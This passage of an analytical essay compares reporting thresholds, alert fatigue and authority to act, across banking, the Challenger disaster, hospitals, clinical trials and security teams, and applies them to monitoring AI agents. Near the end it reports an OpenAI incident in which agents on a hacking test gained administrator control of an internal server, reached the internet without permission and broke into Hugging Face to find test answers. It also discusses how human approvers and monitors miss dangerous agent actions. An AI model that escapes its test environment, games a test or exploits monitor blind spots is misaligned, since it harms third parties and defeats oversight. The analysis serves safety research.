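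A record of that size is expensive, however, and it holds details of many innocent people. Some of it could go without much loss. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023. If the $10,000 threshold, set in 1972, had kept pace with inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer of these reports each year since 2014. GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. GAO is the most disinterested of these sources, but its percentage applies to routine cash reports and is weak evidence about SARs.

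A higher dollar threshold would do less to reduce SARs. In an earlier review, GAO cited a FinCEN analysis showing that if both dollar thresholds had been doubled in 2018, banks would have filed 65 per cent fewer currency reports but only 21 per cent fewer SARs. One would expect this if fear of penalties drives many filings, as Court (2026) argued in *Testimony of John Court*. Court, the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel, told Congress that banks face penalties for accidental omissions and so have strong incentives to over-report. He also objected to a rule that requires a bank to file whenever it cannot identify a lawful purpose for a transaction.

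FinCEN has tried to reduce this defensive filing by clarifying what banks may leave out. In October 2025 it told banks that a transaction close to the $10,000 cash reporting threshold is not suspicious for that reason alone, and that they need not document a decision not to file. Court welcomed the guidance but doubted that bank examiners would follow it. A clear exemption will not reassure banks that expect examiners to second-guess them.

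### Whether AI regulators have too many reports

Bommasani and colleagues apply part of this argument to AI. In their report for California, they recommend that a government reporting system begin with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". They also want regulators to have enough staff to read the reports, and they cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

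But they propose a high bar only as a starting point. Officials would review the reports regularly and widen the criteria when they found a gap, and users could report voluntarily alongside the developers' mandatory reports. A regulator that followed this advice would at first miss some kinds of incident that nobody had thought to define, and the voluntary reports would be its best chance of noticing them.

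Legislators and developers have also made choices that fit the argument. California set the threshold in SB 53 high enough that the law did not apply to the July intrusion. A high threshold protects regulators' time, but it also saves companies money and embarrassment, so the motive can't be inferred from the choice alone. OpenAI similarly has a rule that only the most severe alerts page staff at any hour.

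Regulators may later need their own way to filter reports. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) predict that supervisors will probably receive more reports about AI than they can handle. They simulated a supervisor who receives reports from ordinary users, experts and organised groups of testers, and compared four ways of choosing which to handle: in order of arrival, at random, by priority, and by priority with an effort to cover every type of risk. The two priority-based methods reduced severe risks more, which supports ranking reports, but they also risked neglecting widespread problems reported by ordinary users, who might then stop reporting.

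Part of that result follows from the simulation's assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues scored each report by how easily someone could encounter the risk and how much damage it could do. They also assumed that experts' reports usually concern much greater damage, so ranking by that score was bound to favour experts. The warning is still useful, though, because a real supervisor who made the same assumption would create the same blind spot.

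The prediction of overload is harder to accept for the near future. Counts of the reports AI regulators have received would settle the matter, but they are unknown and shouldn't be assumed to be zero. News coverage offers a rough substitute. Cebrian and colleagues found that the OECD's monitor of news reports peaked at 844 AI incidents and hazards in a month in early 2024, and their worst scenario has the total passing 2,500 a month by 2030. NASA's analysts read about 12,000 aviation reports a month, so an AI regulator with similar resources could read a report on every case in the OECD's peak month or in the 2030 scenario.

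This comparison is limited because regulators may receive many reports that never reach the news, and a technical account of an AI failure could take far longer to read than a pilot's description of a wrong turn. Investigating even a few serious cases would also cost much more than reading thousands of reports. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator's reading time depends mainly on its budget, and that legislators should not assume an overwhelming number of reports when they set a threshold.

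Takáts's model also gives different results for AI developers than for banks. A developer that fears a fine for omission might well report everything, especially if software writes the reports. But that fear depends on how likely the regulator is to discover an unreported event, and for private tests inside a company that chance may be tiny. If investigators uncovered only one in 10,000 of the invented bank's unreported cases, a fine of $1 million would cost the bank an average of about $8 for each suspicious-looking transaction it didn't report, much less than the $50 cost of reporting it.

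If AI developers face odds like those, regulators should expect too few reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. A regulator in that position would need inspections, protected whistleblowers or some other way to find out what developers had left out. A higher threshold would not help. The regulator would need to worry about fines that make companies report everything only if those methods worked and made developers more afraid of being caught.

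## The case that authority to act matters more than volume

Both positions so far assume that a decision-maker who receives the right signal will act on it. The third camp points to disasters in which people received the warning, understood it and carried on. Sometimes those who saw the danger had no power to stop the work. In other cases someone had the power, but no duty to use it and good reasons not to. Changing the number of reports in such an organisation may not change its decisions.

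A calculation with invented numbers shows the argument at its strongest. An accident would cost $500 million, and a pause that would prevent it costs $1 million. The pause is worthwhile once the chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent. But the manager in charge answers for the whole cost of the delay, while most of the cost of an accident would fall on other people. If *C* is the cost of pausing, *H* the cost of the accident and *h* the share of *H* that she would bear, she gains from pausing only when the chance of an accident, *p*, satisfies

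*p* > *C* / (*hH*).

When *h* is 5 per cent, she doesn't pause until her estimate, *p*, reaches 4 per cent. Accurate and important reports that raise it from 0.5 to 2 per cent therefore don't change her decision. If she had a duty to pause at 0.2 per cent, she would pause at her original estimate of 0.5 per cent, without any new reports.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. The morning of the launch was very cold, and one of the joints leaked.

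Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, traced the history of those seals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called what she found the normalisation of deviance: people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal, because earlier departures did no obvious harm. The original design allowed no gas damage to the O-rings at all. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, moved away from that standard in steps:

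1. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten about 0.05 inches into one ring. They blamed flaws in the putty that shielded it and judged the risk acceptable.
2. Erosion appeared again in February 1984. Engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held its seal in a laboratory test. They now expected some erosion and had a limit for it.
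3. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol told reviewers that this was "not desirable but is acceptable", partly because a second ring stood behind the first.
4. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The manager who imposed it then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

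Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard kept moving.

The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the booster joints at the January 1985 launch. NASA's booster managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers then left the conference call to talk privately and withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections.

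This was a failure of authority, but it doesn't fit the third camp's account neatly. The officials who gave final approval had the power to stop the launch, but the booster managers never told them about the argument. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers and specialisms keep knowledge from the people at the top. The engineers also hadn't fully understood their own data. They discussed temperature only for flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. The engineers already had the records to make that comparison, so they needed better analysis and a way to reach senior officials more than they needed further reports.

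Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He argued that managers who wanted to keep to a schedule overrode engineers who knew better, and that describing this as gradual drift excuses the managers. Vaughan replies that the pressure was real but had, over years, shaped what everyone considered acceptable. Thiokol's engineers had themselves recommended accepting the earlier damage, and the managers broke no NASA rule on the final night. Her defenders also cite the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Different managers had come to regard foam strikes as routine. The board that investigated Columbia drew the same parallel, but Vaughan worked with it, so its report is not an independent test of her theory.

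Perrow better explains the night before the Challenger launch, but Vaughan better explains the four years leading up to it. The remedy depends on which explanation is used. A veto for engineers might have stopped the launch in 1986, but they would not have used it in 1984, when they too thought the O-ring erosion was safe.

### Hospitals that collect reports and fix little

Hospitals provide a broader test because many adopted aviation-style reporting after 1999. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* counts more than 4 million reports to the national system for England and Wales since 2003, but notes a lack of evidence that care has become safer.

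In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) attributes the problem to hospitals copying the airlines' reporting systems but neglecting investigation. Aviation had spent decades investigating accidents before it added reporting systems, whereas hospitals built databases and hired few investigators. "We collect too much and do too little," he writes. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English and Welsh data he cites were patients' falls. Macrae argues that repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest an organisation is good at reporting but poor at learning.

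Kaveh Shojania, a patient-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, had made a similar complaint in a 2008 editorial, warning that staff who see no response to their reports will stop sending them. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011), an interview published by a US health research agency, he said the biggest limitation was "the actual fixing part". A hospital can persuade its staff to report more, and it can always respond with a memo or another training session, but fixing a deep fault, such as the way staff identify patients, takes the whole hospital. He doubted that any hospital would manage that even 40 times a year. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3 per cent of processed reports included written advice on preventing a recurrence.

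The most systematic evidence comes from a review of 43 studies, *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015). Eight of the studies compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records, and gave no firm evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined whether hospitals changed their equipment, their organisation or how staff delivered care after incidents were reported, and whether patients came to less harm. The reviewers found practical corrections, such as new labels or checklists, in 33 of those 35. They give no total for the studies that found safer care, but describe about ten as recording fewer errors, injuries or deaths.

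Some of those ten are weak. One group of US hospitals reported a 26 per cent fall in death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, but it was running other safety programmes at the same time. Others measured errors by counting reports, so an apparent improvement could mean that staff had stopped filing them. Safety is hard to measure, and the review can't show that reporting failed to help. It does show that the 33 sets of corrections are poor evidence that the hospitals became safer.

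The successes give the third camp some support. Of 12 studies that described staff training, only one offered evidence that the training directly reduced errors. All four studies of new technology reported success. For instance, one cancer department where staff had delivered parts of a radiation treatment out of sequence changed its system to hide any part not in use for that patient, and recorded no such mistakes afterwards. Changing equipment takes more authority than ordering a training session, which almost any manager can do. Stavropoulou and colleagues also concluded that reporting works best when clinical teams run it themselves, perhaps because those teams can change their own practice.

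But a regulator with authority to act still needs information. One study in the review covered reports of suspected drug reactions submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 1969 and 2002, a period in which 75 drug products left the market because of safety concerns. The agency had the power to act, but it needed reports from a great many doctors and patients to notice rare reactions.

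A large volume of reports can also use up the time that staff need to fix problems. Robert Wachter, a doctor at a San Francisco hospital that received 20,000 reports a year, estimated in The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) that each one took 20 minutes to write and an hour to read and analyse. That came to 26,667 hours of work a year, worth about $1.6 million. These are one doctor's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, a hospital that collects more reports may have less time to act on them. He proposed full reporting all year only for errors that caused harm and a few special categories. Staff would report each other type of incident only in an assigned month, with medication errors in January and falls in February.

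### Stopping rules and people who can use them

People who want to finish a project are badly placed to decide midway how much danger is too much. A clinical trial's plan therefore states, before anyone has seen a result, how large a difference between the patient groups would justify stopping. During the trial, a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians examines the interim figures, which the researchers running the trial usually cannot see.

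That threshold must allow for repeated checks. If a drug has no effect and the board applies the usual 5 per cent test at each of five checks, it has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 solves this by demanding stronger evidence early on. With *K* equally spaced checks, the board considers stopping at check *k* if the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance), exceeds

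*c* × √(*K* / *k*).

For five checks and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm overall, *c* is about 2.04. The thresholds fall from 4.56 at the first check to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

In 1989 the board of a trial called CAST recommended stopping two drugs that doctors widely prescribed to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Boards generally advise the trial's sponsor and can depart from the numerical stopping rule, so the system still depends on judgement, but someone has to defend any decision to continue past the threshold.

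NASA's launch constraint was also a stopping rule, and it failed because the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it himself. A stopping rule therefore needs an owner with no stake in the schedule. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts is another stopping rule, and AI developers' thresholds for releasing models apply the same idea. But AI companies have a harder job than trial boards, because an agent may do something dangerous that nobody thought to list, whereas a trial's designers choose a few outcomes to measure beforehand.

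For such cases the third camp wants a named person who can halt a run on her own judgement. She must be reachable whenever the system is running, and she should not work for the manager whose deadline she might delay. Macrae describes a similar separation at airlines, where an independent safety team runs the reporting system and answers directly to the board, and operating managers must account for the improvements they make. She might halt too many runs, because in the earlier formula someone who loses nothing from a delay has a *C* of zero and would pause at the slightest risk. The company would have to review her unnecessary stops without punishing her for them, or she would soon become as reluctant to halt a run as the manager.

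A duty to answer each report would make inaction visible, because the recipient would have to explain doing nothing. AHRQ PSNet's interview with Shojania praises US Veterans Affairs hospitals, which thank people who report incidents and ask for their comments on the investigation. At Wachter's hospital, a ten-minute reply to each report would take more than 3,300 hours a year, so an organisation that accepts this duty has a reason to limit how many reports it invites. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep records of approvals and escalation routes, which would let an investigator see where a warning stopped.

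Staff who report also need protection. More than half of the 35 hospital studies mentioned the need for confidentiality, less punishment or freedom from blame. After Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission about the Challenger launch, he was shunned at work and left Thiokol. Protection would have spared him that and might have encouraged the next engineer to speak up. It would not have stopped the launch, because his managers had already heard and overruled him.

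### Warnings that nobody picks out

The view that authority matters more than volume would be wrong about any disaster in which someone had the power, duty and incentive to stop but missed the warning among hundreds of others. The 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, comes close. The operators could have shut the plant down, but in the last 11 minutes before the explosion they faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's safety regulator. More authority would have done little to help them, whereas fewer alarms would have helped. A rule to shut down once alarms came that fast might also have helped.

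Famous disasters cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Investigators who search an organisation's files after an accident often find a warning, but they seldom count the similar warnings that people ignored without harm. A fairer test would take a large sample of missed warnings and check whether the person who could have stopped the work had read each one and understood its importance in time. If most had, the third camp would be right. If most had never noticed the warning, the advocates of a shorter or better-ranked queue would have the stronger case. Some failures would fit neither group, such as the breakdown in escalation at OpenAI before the July intrusion.

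## Whether many false alarms make reviewers miss real ones

The comparison of two detectors rested on the assumption that a reviewer recognises every dangerous session she opens. In that case, a false alarm only takes up reading time, and a company that wants more reports can hire more reviewers. But if false alarms also worsen her judgement, so that she misses some dangerous sessions, hiring won't fully solve the problem. Advocates of wide reporting and advocates of a higher bar disagree about whether this happens, and experiments can test it.

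People use the term "alert fatigue" for at least four mechanisms, which make different predictions and need different remedies.

- Learned distrust: a reviewer who has answered many false alarms stops believing the monitor, so she responds late or not at all. Her response should depend on the monitor's precision. The remedy is to remove false alarms.
- Overload: alerts arrive faster than she can think about them. She should do worse as the number per hour or per case rises, even if every alert is real. The remedy is fewer alerts at once, or more staff.
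- Habituation: she has seen the same alert so often that she no longer takes it in. Her response should be strongest when the alert is new and weaken with repetition. The remedy is to suppress repeats or change how the alert looks.
- Rarity: she examines each case, but because nearly all are harmless she wants stronger evidence before calling one dangerous. She should miss more as real cases become rarer, even with unlimited time. The remedy is a queue with a higher share of real cases, or a second reader.

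If a company doubles both the reports it collects and its reviewers, each person reads as many reports as before, so overload should not get worse. But if the extra reports are less likely than the old ones to describe real problems, every reviewer should still become less reliable, because reviewers will trust reports less and real problems will make up a smaller share of what they read.

### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

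Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review that found override rates between 49 and 96 per cent. They add that many overrides are justified, for example when a patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

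An override rate therefore can't measure harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts matter. A doctor who accepts 100 alerts, including all 50 that matter, overrides 90 per cent and misses nothing that matters. A doctor who accepts 200 at random overrides only 80 per cent but can expect to miss 40 of the 50.

Ancker and colleagues tried to find out which mechanism leads clinicians to override alerts. They studied three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records covered about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as overdue vaccines. A typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

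Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30 per cent fall in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each rise of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10 per cent fall in the likelihood of acceptance. But clinicians with more patients or more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders. This pattern fits overload only if overload depends on the number of alerts a clinician faces at once, not on the length of the working day.

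To test for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month the health centres introduced them. Acceptance did not decline over time. In an earlier study that they cite, however, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Perhaps doctors tire of requests to help with research sooner than they tire of advice about the patient in front of them.

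The result on repeats is hard to interpret. A doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March probably still has it in June, so repeats would lower the acceptance rate even if she read each one carefully. The study also compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Removing repeats is still sensible, since it saves time and a repeat rarely contains anything new.

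None of this evidence measures missed dangers. Ancker and colleagues mention one study that comes closest, in which doctors inappropriately overrode more alerts when the software showed them more non-critical alerts at the same time. They also cite an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Both findings can be true, because doctors who see more alerts could override the same share of them but choose the wrong ones more often.

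### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, but most of these alarms require no action. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from 461 adults in intensive care and judged about 89 per cent of them false. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cites older studies in which between 72 and 99 per cent of monitor alarms required no action.

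Nurses may respond more slowly as they hear more alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They counted how many of these alarms each nurse had recently heard from a patient, then timed her response to that patient's next alarm. Responses were slower when nurses had heard more of them, as would be expected if nurses learn to distrust alarms. But the researchers called the work exploratory, and their sample was too small to adjust for several other influences at once. A slower response can also be reasonable, for example when a nurse knows that a restless child keeps dislodging a sensor and setting off false alarms.

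Deaths are more direct evidence of harm. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related patient deaths. But a death can be alarm-related because a nurse ignored the alarm, or because someone had switched it off or set its limits wrongly, so the count doesn't show how alarms contributed to the deaths.

If false alarms cause the slow responses, removing them should improve responses. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a test in which intensive-care nurses received a manual on managing alarms. The share of false alarms fell from 79.5 to 48.9 per cent. Effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor, rose from 38.9 to 46.9 per cent.

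That is a modest gain for a large fall in false alarms. If both percentages cover the same alarms, 51 per cent were real after the change and nurses answered only 47 per cent effectively, so some real alarms still didn't get an effective response. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of fewer false alarms from the effect of the instruction, and a better response to an alarm doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome for the patient.

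Alarm fatigue can also keep people from reducing the alarms that cause it. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses could cut unnecessary alarms by adjusting the limits for each patient, but may not do so because of other demands and fatigue from the alarms themselves.

Asking staff how tired they feel doesn't answer the question either. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. One said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A team that reports little fatigue may therefore have stopped reading its alerts.

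### Dangers that almost never appear

Among the possible mechanisms, rarity has the most direct experimental measurements of missed targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

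A perfectly rational reviewer would also miss more. Let *b* be the base rate, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. To keep her total cost as low as possible, she should call a case dangerous only if the evidence in front of her is at least

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*F* / *M*)

times as likely to come from a dangerous case as from a harmless one. If both errors cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half of the cases are dangerous and 99 when one in a hundred is. It returns to 1 if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Someone who screens for tumours or rogue agents should therefore accept much weaker evidence than someone who looks for tools in a laboratory, but her everyday experience of rare events may pull her towards the stricter threshold.

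In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal screening queue of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the mammograms in the queue showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where the rate was 50 per cent.

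The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. All six readers later spotted seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where one would expect them to try harder because they believed that a patient's life was at stake.

Across many such experiments, people seem to demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but not to get worse at recognising one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for saying that a target was present rose by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. Sensitivity, or how well people can tell a target from a distraction, did not change reliably. Training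 people to recognise danger would therefore leave much of this problem unsolved.

The average shift is probably somewhat overestimated. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, which often means that researchers left weak results unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. People shifted further when they learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they were told so often that nothing was there that they came to expect nothing. Safety reviewers seldom learn immediately whether they were right, so they may shift less than laboratory volunteers.

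Some experiments found that people did not miss rare targets more often, or found a way to remove the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses are slips by people who have fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". Letting people correct their answers eliminated many of the misses. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect remained even when people could correct their answers, so slips are unlikely to explain all of it.

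Even reviewers who see danger fairly often may miss the kinds that almost never occur. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players may not have learned what the rarest items looked like. If so, AI reviewers would face the same problem, since the most worrying behaviour may be something none of them has seen.

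One possible remedy is planting known cases in the queue so that reviewers expect to find something. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not help people find more cancers than having two people screen each image. A second reader is expensive, but can also correct mistakes that have nothing to do with how rare real cases are.

The radiologists' miss rates can be used to roughly correct the earlier comparison of detectors. Because real cases were rare among detector A's alerts, reviewers might miss 30 per cent of the 5 dangerous sessions they could expect to open, and find three or four. With detector B, whose alerts included many more real cases, they might miss only 12 per cent and find about 70 of the 80. Reading an agent's log is very different from reading a mammogram, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the effect. They suggest that frequent false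 alarms do make reviewers miss real cases in the alerts they open, but that reviewers miss many more because they cannot open every alert.

### Security teams

Analysts in security operations centres watch an organisation's networks for intruders, which is closer to the work of an AI company's on-call staff. The best-known missed alarm in this field came during the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, an American retailer. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that the company had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system, which spotted the malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing.

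Learned distrust may explain why Target's Minneapolis team didn't act. The company's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say that such caution is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't want software to interrupt the business over another one. But a single breach can't show how often analysts ignore real alarms, or whether the Minneapolis team would have acted if the system had been more accurate.

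One study of security analysts takes its title from an analyst's estimate that 99 per cent of his team's alarms were false. In its survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. Interviews with 21 staff at seven security operations centres found that many of the alarms analysts dismiss are "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was set to detect, but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a drop-leaf table, and every sale set off an alarm for "drop table", a command that attackers use to delete parts of a database. The team couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

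To remove that alarm, someone has to configure the monitor with what is normal for that business, and a more accurate detector would not change this. AI companies create benign triggers on purpose whenever they test a model's hacking skills, because an agent that follows the test instructions will look like an intruder. They need to configure their monitors with the boundaries of each test, and staff need to distinguish permitted hacking from an agent that has left the test environment.

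These surveys and interviews record what analysts think of their alarms, but don't count the attacks they missed. The participants were also not a random sample, since senior managers distributed the survey and arranged the interviews. In a field study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 security staff judged real alarms and made the right decision 83 per cent of the time. Testing whether false alarms lowered their accuracy would require comparing the same people under a lighter load.

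### People who approve what AI agents do

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic's Claude models write and run code on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and it called the result "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

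An approval rate has the same weakness as a doctor's override rate, because a careful user would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were safe. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude submitted before starting work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, which doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous command.

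Many users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the permission checks, and 62 per cent had either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about certain commands. As at Target, people reconfigured a safeguard they found tiresome. Measures of how well people judge alerts do not capture this harm from frequent alerts.

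Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people miss a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

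Alert fatigue could produce that decline, but so could habituation, the rarity of dangerous commands, or tiredness, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these caused it. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before they had much chance to tire, so reducing the number of requests in a session would address only a small part of the failure that Anthropic measured. The testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from their ordinary work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own files. A developer protecting her own project might do better.

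Anthropic responded by handing most of the decisions to software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported the first release of "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

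This is thin evidence for judging AI safety monitoring. It comes from one company with a commercial interest in the product that replaced human review, and the company hasn't published a version of the experiment in which people saw fewer requests. The testers were also trying to finish a programming task while they reviewed requests. An on-call responder is more like a radiologist, because investigating alerts is her job. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that asking people to approve each step of their own work is a poor way to catch a dangerous step.

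### A limit on alarms per hour

Industrial plants have dealt with alarm overload by setting target alarm rates. After the Milford Haven explosion, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guideline on alarm systems. It classes an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for an operator during normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. Under the guideline, an operator should be able to manage up to about ten alarms in the ten minutes after a serious upset, whereas the alarms at Milford Haven came at about 25 times that rate.

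The American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar figures, with a target of about 150 alarms a day per operator and a manageable maximum of 300. It also counts a notice as an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator. Engineers who apply that rule have to write down what the operator should do about each alarm, and if nobody can think of an action, the notice is logged instead.

These limits rest largely on engineers' experience and surveys of operators, so they are weaker evidence than Evans's study with planted cancers. They also can't be applied directly to AI monitoring, because some alerts take much longer to review than others. A developer who answers 100 permission requests in an eight-hour day gets one about every five minutes, twice the rate the guideline treats as comfortable, but she may need only seconds for each. An on-call responder may need an hour to decide whether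 an agent has escaped its test environment, so even one alert every ten minutes would be far too many for her.

An AI company could still use the method by measuring how long a proper investigation takes and setting the monitor's cut-off so that staff have time to investigate every alert that pages them. It could also insert a few known cases among those alerts to measure how many its staff miss. Limiting the number of alarms addresses only overload. If a plant met the limit by switching off alarms at random, its operators would be no better at believing or recognising the remaining ones.

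## The warnings OpenAI had before the Hugging Face intrusion

Experiments on radiologists and programmers measure how often people overlook a danger, but OpenAI staff noticed several warnings in the summer of 2026. They traced one to its source and let the work continue. From 11 to 13 July, agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

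The table follows the timeline of warnings in OpenAI's August technical report. The "package server" is an internal service that let agents fetch software without going on the internet.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board on the package server, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | None recorded |
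| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a port sweep, a search of the network for machines that accept connections | On-call responders, who trace it to the hacking test | They advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server fails, and monitoring systems raise an alert | Incident responders, who find that agents have gained administrator control of it | They take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
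| 7 July | No new signal | – | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI staff | They ask, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual use of credentials | Incident responders | They stop the tests in progress |
| 20–21 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among files that agents had stored outside the company | OpenAI's responders, then Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks the test, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

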